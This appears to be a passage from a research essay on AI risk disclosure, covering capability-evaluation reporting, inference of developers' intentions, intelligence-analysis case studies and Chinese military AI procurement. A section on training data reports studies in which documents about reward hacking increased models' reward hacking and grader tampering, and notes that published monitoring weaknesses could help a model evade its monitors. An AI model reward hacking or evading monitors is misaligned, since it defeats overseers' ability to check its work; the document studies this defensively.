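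Under STREAM, developers should also report which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one sample answer, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that the capability is absent, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it is present. Readers who know the thresholds can notice when they change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold, which suggests that they might have crossed the old one.

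When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The developer loses no points for the omission. A sample question can also appear with the pathogen's name and the key steps blacked out, as long as readers can still see how hard the question is.

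METR did something similar in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which it tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. SecureBio, which tests models for several developers, states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions and doesn't let developers remove a result because it is unfavourable.

Readers also have less reason to take a redaction as bad news if an outside witness always receives the full file and confirms that it supports the public conclusion. They still have to trust the witness, and some forms of statement tell them very little. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider four options for what evaluators working inside a company could publish: nothing, only the fact that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports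 at least every quarter, with the evaluator in control of the text. An overseer could learn a lot from these reports without the developer having to give a misuser the same details.

### What model reports left out in 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out that spring and early summer, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any.

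Individual tests did worse than these totals suggest, because the totals combine the best of all three reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and met 8 of 22 to the same standard for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps towards making them. Readers couldn't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, although an ability to plan would be much more worrying.

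Developers were therefore more willing to name the danger they were looking for than to explain how they had looked for it. Reed and colleagues point out that details of method may also be commercially valuable, or that developers may not have thought to include them, so the omissions don't necessarily mean that developers consider method more hazardous than purpose. Some omissions clearly had nothing to do with hazards. Google DeepMind left out the scores of human experts, most of which were in published papers. With those scores added, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others.

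A missing detail about method can also hide a capability from both rivals and overseers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on an early version of the virology test, in which a model picks one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a version that requires the model to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35, an improvement that did not appear in OpenAI's figures.

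The comparison covers only three reports, all from companies that were more open than most. Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. Their grades also involve judgement, although two people usually scored each test separately and the companies had a chance to object.

### What outsiders can infer from a list of tests

It is hard to infer a developer's plans from the dangers it tests for, because most developers test for the same ones. Versions of the virology test appear in all three of the 2025 reports. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also uses it on a model built for programming, which does not suggest that the model's developers are interested in viruses. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers the same hazard with other public tests.

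Safety frameworks explain much of the similarity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement because OpenAI's framework tracks these three categories. Anthropic has a framework for complying with Californian and European rules. If nearly every developer runs a test, the fact that one developer ran it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any hypothesis about that developer's plans. The scores still show what a model can do.

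Sometimes the developer didn't choose the tests. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio decided on the methods. The list of tests is therefore better evidence of SecureBio's priorities than of OpenAI's. The report also gives the share of high-risk biology questions that the model refused, which can help an overseer judge the safeguards but can also help someone seeking to misuse a model choose which one to use.

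An unusual test reveals more than a standard one. In 2026 Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on two tests of biological design. In one, the model designs new RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares its results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. In the other, the model predicts which altered versions of a virus's shell will assemble properly. The virus is harmless, and gene therapists use it to carry DNA into cells.

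Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer plans to sell tools for gene therapy. If 30 per cent of developers with such plans would commission tests like these, and 3 per cent of those without, seeing the tests should raise the analyst's estimate to about 53 per cent. But Anthropic presents the tests as an early warning for its CB-2 threat model, because the ability to design biological sequences could contribute to many kinds of threat. In the same system card, Anthropic advertises strong results in protein design and describes an access programme for life scientists. The tests are consistent with both a safety concern and a commercial interest, and Anthropic probably has both.

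Red-team hires are ambiguous in the same way. A company that recruits a specialist in an obscure weapon may be planning work in a related field, or may have seen something alarming in an early version of its model. An analyst who can't tell which may learn little about the company's intentions, but still learns where the company thinks a dangerous capability might lie.

The subject of an exercise can also mislead. In one red-team exercise, Anthropic tested whether its model lets general biologists do a specialist's work. Teams of biologists, with expert help in using the model, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. An outsider who knew only the subject might conclude that Anthropic was especially worried about crops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that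 testers often use harmless substitutes like this because research on real weapons could break laws or treaties, or produce hazardous information. A substitute tests the skill that concerns the testers without revealing which weapon they have in mind.

The best guide to what a developer cares about may be the tests it runs that no framework for catastrophic risk calls for. Anthropic's system card has 27 pages on the model's welfare, including interviews with the model about its circumstances. These pages distinguish Anthropic from a typical developer far better than the model's virology score does, though they reveal something about the company's values rather than a dangerous capability.

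Analysts should be careful about what they infer when a developer drops a test. Anthropic no longer runs some automated tests of AI research skill because recent models have beaten the best human scores. It also plans to drop a test of whether models can evade DNA screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. Without that explanation, readers might have suspected that the results had become too dangerous to publish.

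### Tests and threat models in training data

A test published on the web can end up in the training data of later models, which can then learn the answers, so their scores no longer measure their ability. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely to itself and compares a model's performance on these with its performance on the rest. It also marks its tests with canary strings, unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions and blocked certain websites so that the models couldn't look up the answers. These precautions protect the tests but make them harder for outsiders to check.

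A more speculative worry is that models might imitate the bad behaviour that safety researchers describe. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on generated documents claiming that Claude often reward hacks, which means getting a high score in ways that go against the user's intent. The documents discussed the behaviour without giving examples of it. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent of responses. Training it instead on documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent.

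This result supports an argument for sharing new threat models privately with the few people who can act on them. The argument is strongest for a threat that would be catastrophic, that few people would think of and that nobody has described in public. But secrecy would also hide the threat from independent researchers, who might find a defence or show that it is unrealistic.

Most of the change in the experiment came within the first 59 million tokens, or roughly 44 million words, about as much as 500 long books. Few threat models will ever have that much written about them, which is one reason for calm. Another is that after realistic fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the models tampered with the code that graded them no more than usual, although some milder effects, such as flattering users about their politics, persisted in some cases. Hu and colleagues also found a sign that the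 influence can remain hidden. Some models seemed normal after fine-tuning, but when further training rewarded cheating, those trained on the documents reasoned about maximising reward much more often than the others.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different mixtures of text, then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations. The table gives the share of bad choices before fine-tuning.

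| Text about AI in the training data | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none in situations they didn't cover. After fine-tuning, the model that had seen them made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Removing text about AI made more difference. But the filter took out nearly all discussion of AI, including science fiction, so we can't tell from this result how much harm published threat models do. Stories of AI behaving well worked far better than removing text, and their benefit lasted through fine-tuning. These were small models answering two-choice questions, so a large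 model acting on its own might respond differently. Still, the experiment suggests that developers can counteract alarming text more effectively by adding examples of AI behaving well than by asking researchers not to publish.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary publications affect models too. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who saw signs that earlier alignment papers had influenced a model's behaviour in some of their tests. Those papers contained very little text compared with what Hu and colleagues used, but it is easier to influence a model's behaviour in a test that resembles a published one than to change its behaviour in general.

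Descriptions of safeguards may be more dangerous to publish than descriptions of threats, because a model could use them to avoid detection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic described certain weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Such details of method could help a model already inclined to evade its monitors, whatever caused that inclination. Later training can discourage cheating, but it may not remove a model's knowledge of how its monitors work. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter detailed discussions of monitoring out of their training data, which would protect only the models of developers who do this filtering.

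## How intelligence analysts infer purpose from purchases and research

Intelligence analysts, unlike readers of a system card, often study people who want to mislead them. Most of what is known about inferring purpose from purchases and papers comes from weapons programmes, where historians and official inquiries could later check the analysts' conclusions.

### Capabilities and intentions

A capability is what a country or company could do, and an intention is what it plans to do. Capabilities usually leave physical traces. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an analyst can estimate a factory's missile output from its size. An intention may leave no trace until somebody acts on it, and it can change in an afternoon, whereas a factory takes years to build. Sometimes the leaders haven't decided what they will do. One capability can also serve several intentions. For example, a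 plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence about intentions into signals and indices. A signal, such as a promise or a diplomatic note, is as easy for a liar to send as for an honest person. An index is a statement or act that observers trust because they think it is tied to what the actor wants or can do, which makes it hard to fake. (Bostrom's "signalling hazards" come mostly from what Jervis would call indices.) The purpose that a developer writes on a model card is a signal, while an architecture that suits only phones and a large sum spent on a particular dataset are both indices.

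Jervis recognised that a deceiver who knows which indices an observer is watching can try to fake them. In 1944 the Allies put dummy landing craft in English harbours to make Germany expect an invasion at Calais. The dummies cost far less than a second invasion fleet. A purchase is therefore good evidence of a buyer's intentions only if it would be expensive for a buyer with other intentions. A $50,000 dataset is stronger evidence when a small company buys it than when a defence ministry does, because the ministry could easily afford it as a decoy.

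People don't always trust the evidence that is hardest to fake. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Yarhi-Milo studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. Her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) drew on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from the same three cases. She found that political leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side, and sometimes ignored actions that would have been hard to fake. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's stock of weapons.

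Neville Chamberlain is the notorious example of a leader who trusted his impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. But personal impressions can also be right. Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev several times and correctly came to believe that he wanted to end the Cold War, while the Soviet arsenal was still enormous.

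Yarhi-Milo's work examines which indicators people found credible, so it can't settle which ones deserved to be believed. Intelligence services may count weapons partly because weapons can be counted and the services have the staff and satellites to do it. An analyst may judge an AI programme mainly by its number of chips for the same reason. An analyst can infer a good deal from that number about how large a model the programme can train, but very little about what the model is for.

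### Weighing rival explanations

The best-known procedure for this kind of problem is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer described in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He worried that analysts settle early on the explanation that seems most likely and then collect facts that fit it, without noticing that the same facts also fit other explanations.

In Heuer's method, the analyst first lists every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who think differently, and then lists the evidence. The analyst puts the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits them all equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 or, in Heuer's term, no "diagnosticity".

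Suppose a government's marine institute is training a model to recognise ships and won't say why. An analyst thinks of three explanations and, before looking at the evidence, gives illegal fishing a 50 per cent chance, port traffic 40 per cent and naval targeting 10 per cent. The table shows how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

| Evidence | Catching illegal fishing | Managing port traffic | Finding naval targets |
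|---|---|---|---|
| The institute buys graphics processors | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| It buys satellite images of ships | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It pays for labels that name classes of warship | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| The model must run without a network connection | 40% | 5% | 60% |

The processors and images do not help the analyst judge which explanation is right, even though they may account for most of the budget. The other two rows raise the probability of naval targeting from 10 to 77 per cent, using the same calculation as the earlier example of a programme with a suspicious fine-tuning target.

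Heuer also advised analysts to check how far a conclusion depends on a few items. If the warship labels were already included in a standard set of images, that row no longer favours any explanation, and the probability of naval targeting falls to 21 per cent, while illegal fishing leads with 71 per cent. An analyst who finds that the conclusion depends this heavily on the labels should investigate them first.

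Heuer's own version doesn't require probabilities. Analysts mark evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it over the one with the most in its favour. They keep an explanation that has no support yet until something contradicts it. They report their conclusion along with how likely the alternatives are and which future events would change their minds. In the example, an order for records of fishing permits should change their minds.

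The procedure can't help an analyst who never thinks of the right explanation, for example that the marine institute might be building a search-and-rescue system. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer's chapter on the method, points out that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. There is also little evidence that the procedure improves judgement. Dhami et al. (2019) describe it as an attempt to prevent confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They tested it on 50 intelligence analysts, with mixed results. Those trained in the method didn't follow all its steps, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. Looking for evidence that separates explanations is a sound idea, but filling in a table doesn't guarantee that an analyst will do it well.

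### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. Officials abroad seized a shipment, and the agencies obtained samples. The tubes were about 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls roughly 3.3 millimetres thick.

The CIA thought Iraq wanted the aluminum tubes as spinning rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind needed for a bomb. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons, agreed. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were more likely to be bodies for a small artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic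 Energy Agency (IAEA) sided with the Department of Energy.

Arranged as Heuer recommended, the technical evidence looks like this.

| Evidence | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for rotors | Common in rockets, including Iraq's own |
| Dimensions | Too narrow and too thick-walled for an efficient rotor | The same as in Iraq's existing rocket |
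| Precision | Looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges | Tighter than a rocket seems to need |
| Quantity | Enough for at least 100,000 machines | Plausible for a weapon fired in barrages |

Only the precision of the tubes was hard to explain if they were meant for rockets, and it didn't fit centrifuges well either. The size of the order should have made analysts doubt the centrifuge explanation. About 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this poor design could have produced material for one bomb a year, and no country with a new nuclear programme had run anything near 100,000. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the CIA instead concluded from the size of the order that Iraq was planning a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges.

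The worst mistakes were about rockets. The Army's specialists thought the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, and the CIA became more confident because they were the recognised experts. But the Army's main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Department of Energy had circulated them in August 2001. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* recounts that the specialists compared the tubes with two American rockets. The obvious comparison was with the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian rocket's specifications, but in September 2002 the agency decided it didn't need them because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s.

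Supporters of the centrifuge explanation also overstated how well it fit by matching some of the tubes' dimensions to one old centrifuge design and the rest to another. Brookings compares this to finding a creature that weighs 50 pounds, like a child, and stands six feet tall, like an adult, and concluding that it must be human.

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could, with some difficulty, make centrifuges from the tubes. Many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq meant to. But the tubes could have been used in centrifuges whether Iraq wanted them for rockets or for bombs, so this didn't show which purpose it had. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, since a general-purpose model can do many things its developer never intended.

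Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the Army's specialists called this a poorly disguised cover story. They were right to give the statement little weight, because Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. But by treating the statement as further evidence of guilt, they made their theory almost impossible to disprove.

The intelligence agencies were suspicious because they didn't want to be fooled again. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had found that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than any intelligence service had realised. That failure also shows that capabilities can be hidden, at least from observers who are looking for the wrong thing.

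In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and most of them called the tubes "compelling evidence". Only the State Department's bureau rejected the overall conclusion. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but accepted that Iraq was rebuilding because of other clues, including attempts to buy magnets and reports of uranium from Niger. The magnets had other uses, and the Niger documents were forged. One of the department's analysts later admitted that the department hadn't wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding, but he denied that anyone had pressured it.

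After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for weapons, found no sign of a nuclear weapons programme after 1991. It concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The rockets had been inaccurate, and in 2000 an Iraqi committee tightened the specifications to try to improve them. The lead production engineer then set one tolerance twice as tight as necessary to make sure the tubes would pass military inspection. Some engineers seem to have asked for extra precision mainly to look effective to a demanding boss. Shortly before the war, Iraq was making rockets from cruder tubes of its own.

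A buyer may specify more precision than it needs, perhaps out of fear or inexperience, but the American analysts had assumed that the precision was necessary. An AI laboratory's orders could mislead in the same way if, for example, a manager tried to protect next year's budget by requesting more computing power than the project could use.

A presidential commission on the intelligence failure reported in 2005 that the main problem was poor analysis. It found that scarce information also contributed, but that the important technical facts about the tubes were available before the war. It found no evidence that political pressure changed the analysts' judgements.

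The case suggests that disclosing a purpose does not always reveal more than disclosing a method. Iraq told the truth about what the tubes were for, but hardly anyone who doubted it changed their mind. The best evidence of what Iraq intended was the tubes' measurements, which are facts about method. Analysts could use them only if they knew what Iraq's existing rocket looked like.

### What Georgy Flyorov learned from missing papers

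In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a 28-year-old Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign physics journals. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger, so he knew the field well enough to notice that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start work on its own.

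He was right. Since early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard had been urging colleagues to keep their fission results from Germany, and by 1940 American physicists had arranged to withhold sensitive papers.

A lack of publications is informative only when an observer has good reason to expect some. If a journal normally prints one fission paper a year, a year without any is unremarkable. Flyorov had good reason to expect papers on fission, because it was one of the most exciting subjects in physics and researchers had recently been publishing on it as fast as they could.

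But fission papers could also have disappeared from the journals because physicists had left the field for other war work, such as radar. Suppose that before he looked, Flyorov had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that fission research was still open, a 50 per cent chance that physicists had moved to other war work, and a 10 per cent chance that there was a secret bomb project. Suppose also that the journals would contain no fission papers 1 per cent of the time if research were open, 60 per cent if physicists had moved to other work, and 90 per cent if there were a secret project. Finding none would then raise the probability of a secret project from 10 to 23 per cent, but other war work would still be the most likely explanation, at 76 per cent.

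The silence would be stronger evidence of a secret project if only fission papers had vanished while other physics papers kept appearing, because a general move to war work would be a less plausible explanation. If such a move had only a 10 per cent chance of producing that pattern, and the other figures stayed the same, the probability of a secret project would rise above 60 per cent.

An American who noticed early in 1942 that nuclear papers were missing from Soviet journals, and who reasoned as Flyorov did, would have wrongly inferred a Soviet bomb project. In 1995 the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had helped to start the British bomb project, explained in a review for The New York Review of Books that Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists were busy with ordinary war work.

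Flyorov's own discovery, which he and Petrzhak had announced in an American journal, also drew no American response. According to a Soviet account quoted by Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, that silence helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed. But Ptak points out that Americans had another reason not to reply in 1940, since Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler the year before.

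Flyorov's success as an analyst is clearer than his influence. Högselius and Klüppelberg explain in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had reported on the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Peierls's review leaves open whether the letter alone made a difference. On 28 September 1942 the Soviet government ordered physicists to resume research and report on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Wilson Center credits both Stalin's scientists and his spies with prompting the small programme that followed.

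When American physicists withheld their fission results, Flyorov knew the subject well enough to infer the purpose of their work from the missing papers, but he couldn't infer their methods. To hide the purpose too, they would have had to keep publishing harmless fission papers, much as Andrew Wiles released old work while proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

The same inference is harder to make about AI companies. Large developers withhold most of their training methods for commercial reasons, so an analyst should generally expect no paper, whatever the company is planning. An analyst would learn more if a group that published regularly on several subjects stopped publishing on just one, or if well-known researchers stopped publishing but didn't change jobs. Even then, the reason might only be that the subject had become profitable.

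### When civilian and military uses look alike

The purpose of the tubes was hard to infer because rockets and centrifuges could use similar parts. Vaynman and Volpe study how such overlap affects arms control in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Because nearly every military technology has some civilian use, they compare technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use them (integration).

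Distinguishability depends on four things:

- whether the military and civilian versions look different
- whether engineers develop them in different ways
- whether their owners deploy them differently
- how long it takes to convert one into the other.

In Bayesian terms, when military and civilian versions are hard to distinguish, seeing the technology has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A technology's purpose can become easier to identify over time, as happened with long-range rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spaceflight. American satellites could find the sites, but analysts struggled to tell the two programmes apart. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still took off from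 open pads, while missiles stood in underground silos. American analysts could easily distinguish them, and the two countries agreed to limits without inspections. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart.

By the 1980s, a spacecraft that was able to reach satellites and repair them could equally well disable them. The United States regarded its Space Shuttle as civilian, but the Soviet Union wanted talks on anti-satellite weapons to cover it. American officials suspected Soviet spacecraft of having hidden military uses.

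Inspectors can sometimes find out what outside observers can't, but governments are less willing to let them in when a technology is integrated with the rest of the military and the economy. Nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy, so an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Satellites, however, were supporting conventional forces and a growing number of businesses by the 1980s. In 1984 the Reagan administration warned that the inspections needed to enforce a ban on anti-satellite weapons could expose an unacceptable amount of other information.

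Vaynman and Volpe combine the two scales into four groups.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Good prospects for agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements with limited or no inspection (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | Agreements with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

They tested this scheme on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral. None counted against it, although they also decided how to classify each technology. They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no verification system.

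Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any clue to their use inside the software, so an inspector would need access to that software. But they also expect AI to spread through the armed forces and the economy, so governments will fear that an inspector with that access could learn about other weapons or commercial products.

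This is a forecast, since AI isn't among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe included only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, as AI often does. They also treat AI as a single technology, although some AI systems are much easier to identify than others. An ordinary language model reveals little about its owner's plans, whereas a model trained only to guide a particular missile would be about as ambiguous as the missile. As with rockets, military and civilian AI could become easier to tell apart if their designs diverge.

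Given the forecast, though, an analyst has good reason to expect to learn little from a general-purpose model's architecture alone. The forecast also implies that a government may refuse to let an overseer inspect a model, even one with an innocent purpose, because the inspection would reveal too much about how it was built. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to agree on how they will use AI than on which systems they may build. Other countries could then watch for harmful actions without inspecting the software, but they would learn of a violation only after the damage had been done.

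## What purchases and data contracts reveal about AI programmes

An army that wants an outside company to build an AI model has to tell the company what the model is for, and a developer that hires lawyers to write training material has to tell them what to write. An intelligence analyst or rival developer who finds these instructions can read the programme's purpose in the buyer's own words, even if military models look much like civilian ones, as Vaynman and Volpe expect.

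### What the Chinese army asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposal that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. A request for proposal describes what a buyer wants and invites companies to bid. The researchers work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

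The researchers used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out AI-related requests from a larger collection of PLA purchasing documents. The model also translated the requests into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and consulted the Chinese text of the requests they analysed. They counted data collection and hardware that might run AI as AI-related purchases, so the 9,000 requests weren't necessarily all for AI systems.

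Many of the requests concerned the sea. The PLA wanted software to track ships by combining data from satellites, drones and sonar, and better ways to detect submarines, where the United States has an advantage. It also sought programs to summarise world events and help commanders plan, tools for tracking satellites, and systems for making and detecting fake video. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

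A stated task often had more than one possible use.

| What the PLA requested | Possible military purpose | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of underwater temperature | Finding submarines with sonar | Fishing, weather forecasting |
| Algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit | Tracking it for an attack | Routine monitoring of objects in space |
| Software to check phones for gambling | Finding soldiers who might be security risks | Watching civilians |
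| Tests of various encryption methods | Reading other countries' messages | Protecting China's own networks |

In the last case, a technical detail revealed more than the stated task did. The list of encryption methods apparently included MISTY1, which Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

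Probasco and colleagues also relied on technical details when they couldn't tell whether a request was about choosing targets or only surveillance. The Chinese word for "target" can simply mean an object that software should detect, so they looked at the data quality required, because guiding a weapon usually takes better data than surveillance does. Both inferences count in favour of method disclosure. The inference about underwater temperature depends on who published the request. They reasonably assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA had published it, but a fisheries institute could have published the same text.

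### Why the army was so explicit

The PLA usually keeps its work on space and cyber weapons secret, yet it described some of what it wanted in detail. Probasco and colleagues think it was trying to reach commercial companies that had never worked with it, because China's state-owned defence groups had struggled to develop the technology. Companies with no military contacts would need those details to know what the PLA wanted.

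Militaries may also publish procurement notices to fight corruption. *PLA Procurement Website* (Lewis, 2005) recounts that when the PLA launched such a site in 2005, an officer of China's armed police said it would help to end "behind-door" deals. Publishing a notice makes it harder for an officer to steer the contract to a friend, but it also lets foreign analysts see what the military wants to buy.

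Both reasons make it less likely that the PLA published the requests to mislead foreigners, since false requests would waste the time of the companies it hoped to attract. Still, a few decoys would cost almost nothing, because a buyer can publish a request without ever awarding a contract. In Jervis's terms, a request is a signal, while a contract the PLA has paid for is closer to an index.

Most of the PLA's requests had small budgets, and many required delivery within three to six months. That is enough time to adapt existing software or build a prototype, but not to equip a navy. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA was experimenting widely and didn't expect every project to succeed.

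If so, a single request is weak evidence of what the army will eventually use, while several requests for the same thing are much stronger evidence. If one prototype in five leads to a working system, five independent attempts have a 67 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). But the attempts may not be independent, because they could all fail for lack of the same data, or some of the requests could be the same project advertised again after the first call attracted no suitable bidder.

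### What the requests leave out

The collection contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons systems, so the most important military AI projects may be missing from it. It also can't show whether suppliers delivered working products or whether soldiers ever used them.

Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task, because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. Their finding that the PLA emphasised American advantages at sea and in space therefore rests on their judgement from reading the requests. Analysts who already expect China to worry about American submarines may be more likely to notice requests about them.

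Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because the requests are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues quote from them but don't cite individual documents, partly because the material is sensitive, and ask readers to contact them with questions. The PLA may have removed the requests because foreigners were reading them, or a website may have deleted old notices. The PLA kept publishing requests, though. In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that dozens of PLA purchasing documents from the previous six months had asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

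### Contracts and journal articles

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that didn't describe themselves as state-owned. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did, but their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies.

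The prices support the idea that the PLA was experimenting. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 gave a value, and these contracts came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The notices can show who did the work and what it cost but reveal almost nothing about its purpose. For example, Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm".

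The two collections can't be used to work out how many requests led to contracts. The requests include announcements of planned purchases as well as calls for bids, so one purchase may appear more than once.

An older CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), used a third kind of source, Chinese journal articles. Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. They complained that some military data existed only on paper, and that China had little combat data because it hadn't fought a war for more than four decades. They also doubted that people would trust AI systems that couldn't explain their recommendations.

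| Source | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, 2023–2024 | What PLA units wanted and often how soon | Whether anyone built it or used it |
| Contract awards, 2023–2024 | Who won the work and usually the price | Whether the product worked, and often what it was for |
| Journal articles, 2020–2022 | Which problems experts were willing to discuss | Whether they were right, or whether commanders agreed |

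The articles may be self-censored, and some of the writers had no access to secret projects. Bresnick allowed for self-censorship by treating a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacked it. This seems sensible, though experts also recommend improvements to things that already work.

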